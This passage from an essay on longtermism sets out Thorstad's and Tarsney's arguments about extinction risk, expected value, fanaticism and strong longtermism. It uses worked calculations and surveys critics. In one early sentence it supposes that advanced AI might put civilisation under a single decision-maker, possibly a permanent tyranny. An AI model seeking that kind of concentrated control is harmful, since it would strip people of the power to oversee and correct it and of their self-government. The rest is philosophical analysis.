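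None of this establishes that the risk will fall. But Thorstad's paper leaves out one important argument, that advanced AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under a single decision-maker able to control the risks. This could bring lasting safety or permanent tyranny, so the argument supports long survival more clearly than it supports a good future.

But the expected loss can be large even if the danger probably won't pass. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century for ever and a 1% chance that it falls to one in ten million per century after this one. If humanity survived this century, it could expect about 100,000 more, so cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would add about 2,000 expected centuries. If the risk were certain to stay at 20% in later centuries, the same cut would add a tenth of a century. Doubts about the time of perils therefore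 make the expected loss small only if they are extreme.

### Tarsney's test

Even if the future is vast, people may not be able to affect it predictably. That would challenge longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on the effects of our actions on the far future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Tarsney tests whether the future's value grows faster than our influence over it fades.

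Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is to fund global health programmes, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is to reduce the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years. He supposes that if everyone worked only on this for the full thousand years, they could raise the chance of survival by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He thinks this figure is far too pessimistic, but uses it because he wants assumptions that make the case for longtermism harder.

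After a thousand years, humanity starts to settle space at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people on average and Earth supports six billion. Events that cancel the benefit of the original spending happen at a yearly rate r. Humanity might die out anyway, or if it had already died out, another civilisation might take its place. The expected value is

p × ∫ [E + S × n(t)] × e⁻ʳᵗ dt

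where p is the change in the chance of survival, E the yearly value of life on Earth, S the yearly value per settled star, n(t) the number of stars settled by time t, and e⁻ʳᵗ the chance that nothing has yet cancelled the benefit. When n(t) grows with the cube of time, the integral contains

∫ t³ × e⁻ʳᵗ dt = 6/r⁴

so making r ten times smaller can make the result 10,000 times larger.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Value compared with health spending | Time for 99% of the value to arrive |
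| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 times | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 times | 100,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 times | 1 million years |
| 1 in a million | 47 million times | 5.6 million years |
| 1 in a billion | 4 × 10¹⁵ times | 10 billion years |

If humanity settles space, the two options are equally good at a rate of 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. If humanity never leaves Earth, the longtermist option is better only if the rate is below about one in 80 million a year, which is roughly 10,000 times lower.

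The last column also affects how much distant galaxies matter. At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers travel about 560,000 light-years in 5.6 million years, less than a quarter of the way to Andromeda. With one cancelling event per million years, nearly all the value therefore comes from the Milky Way and its immediate surroundings. Galaxies hundreds of millions of light-years away contribute most of the value only when the rate is closer to one event per billion years.

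Thorstad objects that settlers wouldn't move on at once. If each new planet needs a thousand years to mature before its people travel five light-years to the next, the rate at which the options are equal falls to about 0.0000145 a year, almost ten times lower. A delay that long is plausible for families looking for more room, but less so for self-replicating probes.

Tarsney reaches his main conclusion by allowing for uncertainty about his own numbers. He assumes at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that settlement happens and, independently, at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events occur no more than once per million years. Those assumptions alone make the longtermist option worth 47 times the health spending. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that settlers use starlight to run 10²⁵ minds around each star raises this to about 10¹¹ times.

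Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives this challenge for anyone who simply maximises expected value. On some reasonable views about the future, however, the result depends almost entirely on very unlikely outcomes. In the last calculation, the favourable conditions have a joint probability of 10⁻¹², and the chance that the money makes the difference between survival and extinction is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The advantage therefore depends on a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. An anonymous reviewer thought that the chance of so many minds per star might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would remove that possibility from the calculation. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident but accepts that his own bounds are partly subjective.

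### Should tiny chances decide?

If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, judging options by expected value makes a gamble with a big enough prize better than a certain benefit, however large the benefit and however small the chance of winning. Philosophers call this fanaticism. It implies that we should let a billion people die for a one-in-10³⁰ chance of creating enough happy lives elsewhere, which few would accept.

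Rejecting fanaticism also has a cost, as the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in 2020. Suppose you can save 1,000 lives for certain, or save 10,000 with a 99% chance. The gamble seems better. Now suppose you can keep swapping, each time for ten times as many lives and 99% of the previous chance. Each swap looks as good as the first, but after about 1,400 of them, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. There are three ways to respond:

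- Accept the final gamble, and with it fanaticism.
- Refuse one of the swaps, and hold that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slightly lower chance.
- Hold that each gamble is better than the one before it but that the last is not better than the first, which makes it hard to choose consistently.

Hayden Wilkinson gave another argument for fanaticism in 2022. If we refuse such gambles, our choice can depend on how much good there is in places we can't affect, such as ancient Egypt. We might know that we would accept the gamble whatever we learned about those places, yet have to refuse it until we found out.

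A limit on value avoids fanaticism because no prize is then large enough to make up for a tiny chance of winning it. If the best possible future were only twice as good as a comfortable plateau, it would not be worth giving up a certain plateau for less than a 50% chance of the best future. This means refusing one of the later swaps. Physics also limits the prizes, at least on current estimates. Going from 1,000 lives to Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ takes 55 swaps, which leaves a 58% chance of success. The paradox in its pure form therefore requires larger prizes than the reachable universe seems able to provide.

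Another option is to ignore any chance below some threshold, but this can rule out donations whose combined effect would be well worth having. Suppose a million donors could together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, so that each lowers it by one in 100 million. Under a rule that ignores chances below one in a million, every donor should keep their money.

Tarsney measures how far a choice depends on unlikely outcomes by removing the best and worst cases until the preferred option changes. On pessimistic assumptions, removing outcomes with a total probability of 10⁻¹⁸ might be enough to favour the health spending. On optimistic assumptions, the total might have to be 10⁻⁸ or more. Both probabilities are small, but they are the chances that a single grant matters, which is a separate question from whether humanity faces a serious risk.

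For humanity as a whole, the relevant probabilities need not be tiny. If the risk of extinction is 10% and a joint effort could reduce it to 9%, the effort has a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing extinction. If a surviving humanity has a 10% chance of reaching maturity and lasting, the effort has a one-in-a-thousand chance of securing that future. People wear seat belts against much smaller risks. The case for treating a 10% risk of extinction as a serious loss therefore does not depend on fanaticism, as Bostrom's example of reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point does.

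Infinite value causes a different problem. Any action with some chance of producing an infinite good has infinite expected value, so expected value can't rank such actions against each other. Thorstad suggests three replies: that humanity may be unable to create infinite value in the finite region it can reach, that tiny chances of infinite gain raise the same worry about fanaticism, and that theories of infinite value are too unsettled to guide decisions. These seem good reasons not to base the case for maturity on infinite value, but they don't show how to assign it a probability of exactly zero.

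### Strong longtermism and its critics

A loss can be enormous even if nobody now alive can do much to prevent it. Strong longtermism adds the claim that we can often do a lot to prevent such a loss. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2019), Greaves and MacAskill defended this view against objections about the facts, what is valuable and how to decide under uncertainty. They revised the paper in 2021, and it became a chapter of an Oxford University Press collection in 2025.

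The view has two versions. The first is about value, and holds that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The second holds that we ought to choose such options. The second is stronger, because someone could agree that reducing extinction risk would do the most good but deny that people must give up their own projects to do it.

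Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the search for dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s cost 14 cents per expected life saved, with nearly all of those lives in the future. Thorstad puts the cost of saving a life with bed nets at about $5,000, over 35,000 times as much. The estimate of future lives could therefore be 10,000 times too high and the asteroid search would still look better. Only a larger error, such as the millionfold differences in Thorstad's corrections, would reverse the comparison.

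Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard case covers only a few risks and a few kinds of decision. It might apply to a foundation choosing its next grant but have little bearing on most of what governments and individuals do.

Other critics reject the way the case adds up value. Emma Curran and Karri Heikkinen examine views on which many tiny benefits to different people can't outweigh a large benefit to one. A small cut in extinction risk gives each possible future person only a minute extra chance of living, while a bed net might increase the chance of survival of a child alive now by much more. Richard Pettigrew considers people who give extra weight to the worst outcomes. If a long future could be terrible, they might see survival as the riskier option. Chiara Cordelli's work on reparations raises the possibility that duties to correct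 past injustices come before any duty to improve the far future.

The objection from cluelessness applies even to someone who accepts all the arithmetic. A driver might accidentally kill a person who would have founded a world government, or that person's main opponent, and nobody can say which death would be better for the next million years. Reducing extinction risk seems to avoid this problem, because we can identify some of the dangers and know that humanity must survive them to achieve anything later. Thorstad doubts that it avoids the problem completely. If leading estimates omitted persistent risk, other dangers and falling birth rates, they may also omit factors that nobody has thought of yet, which could raise or lower the value of survival.
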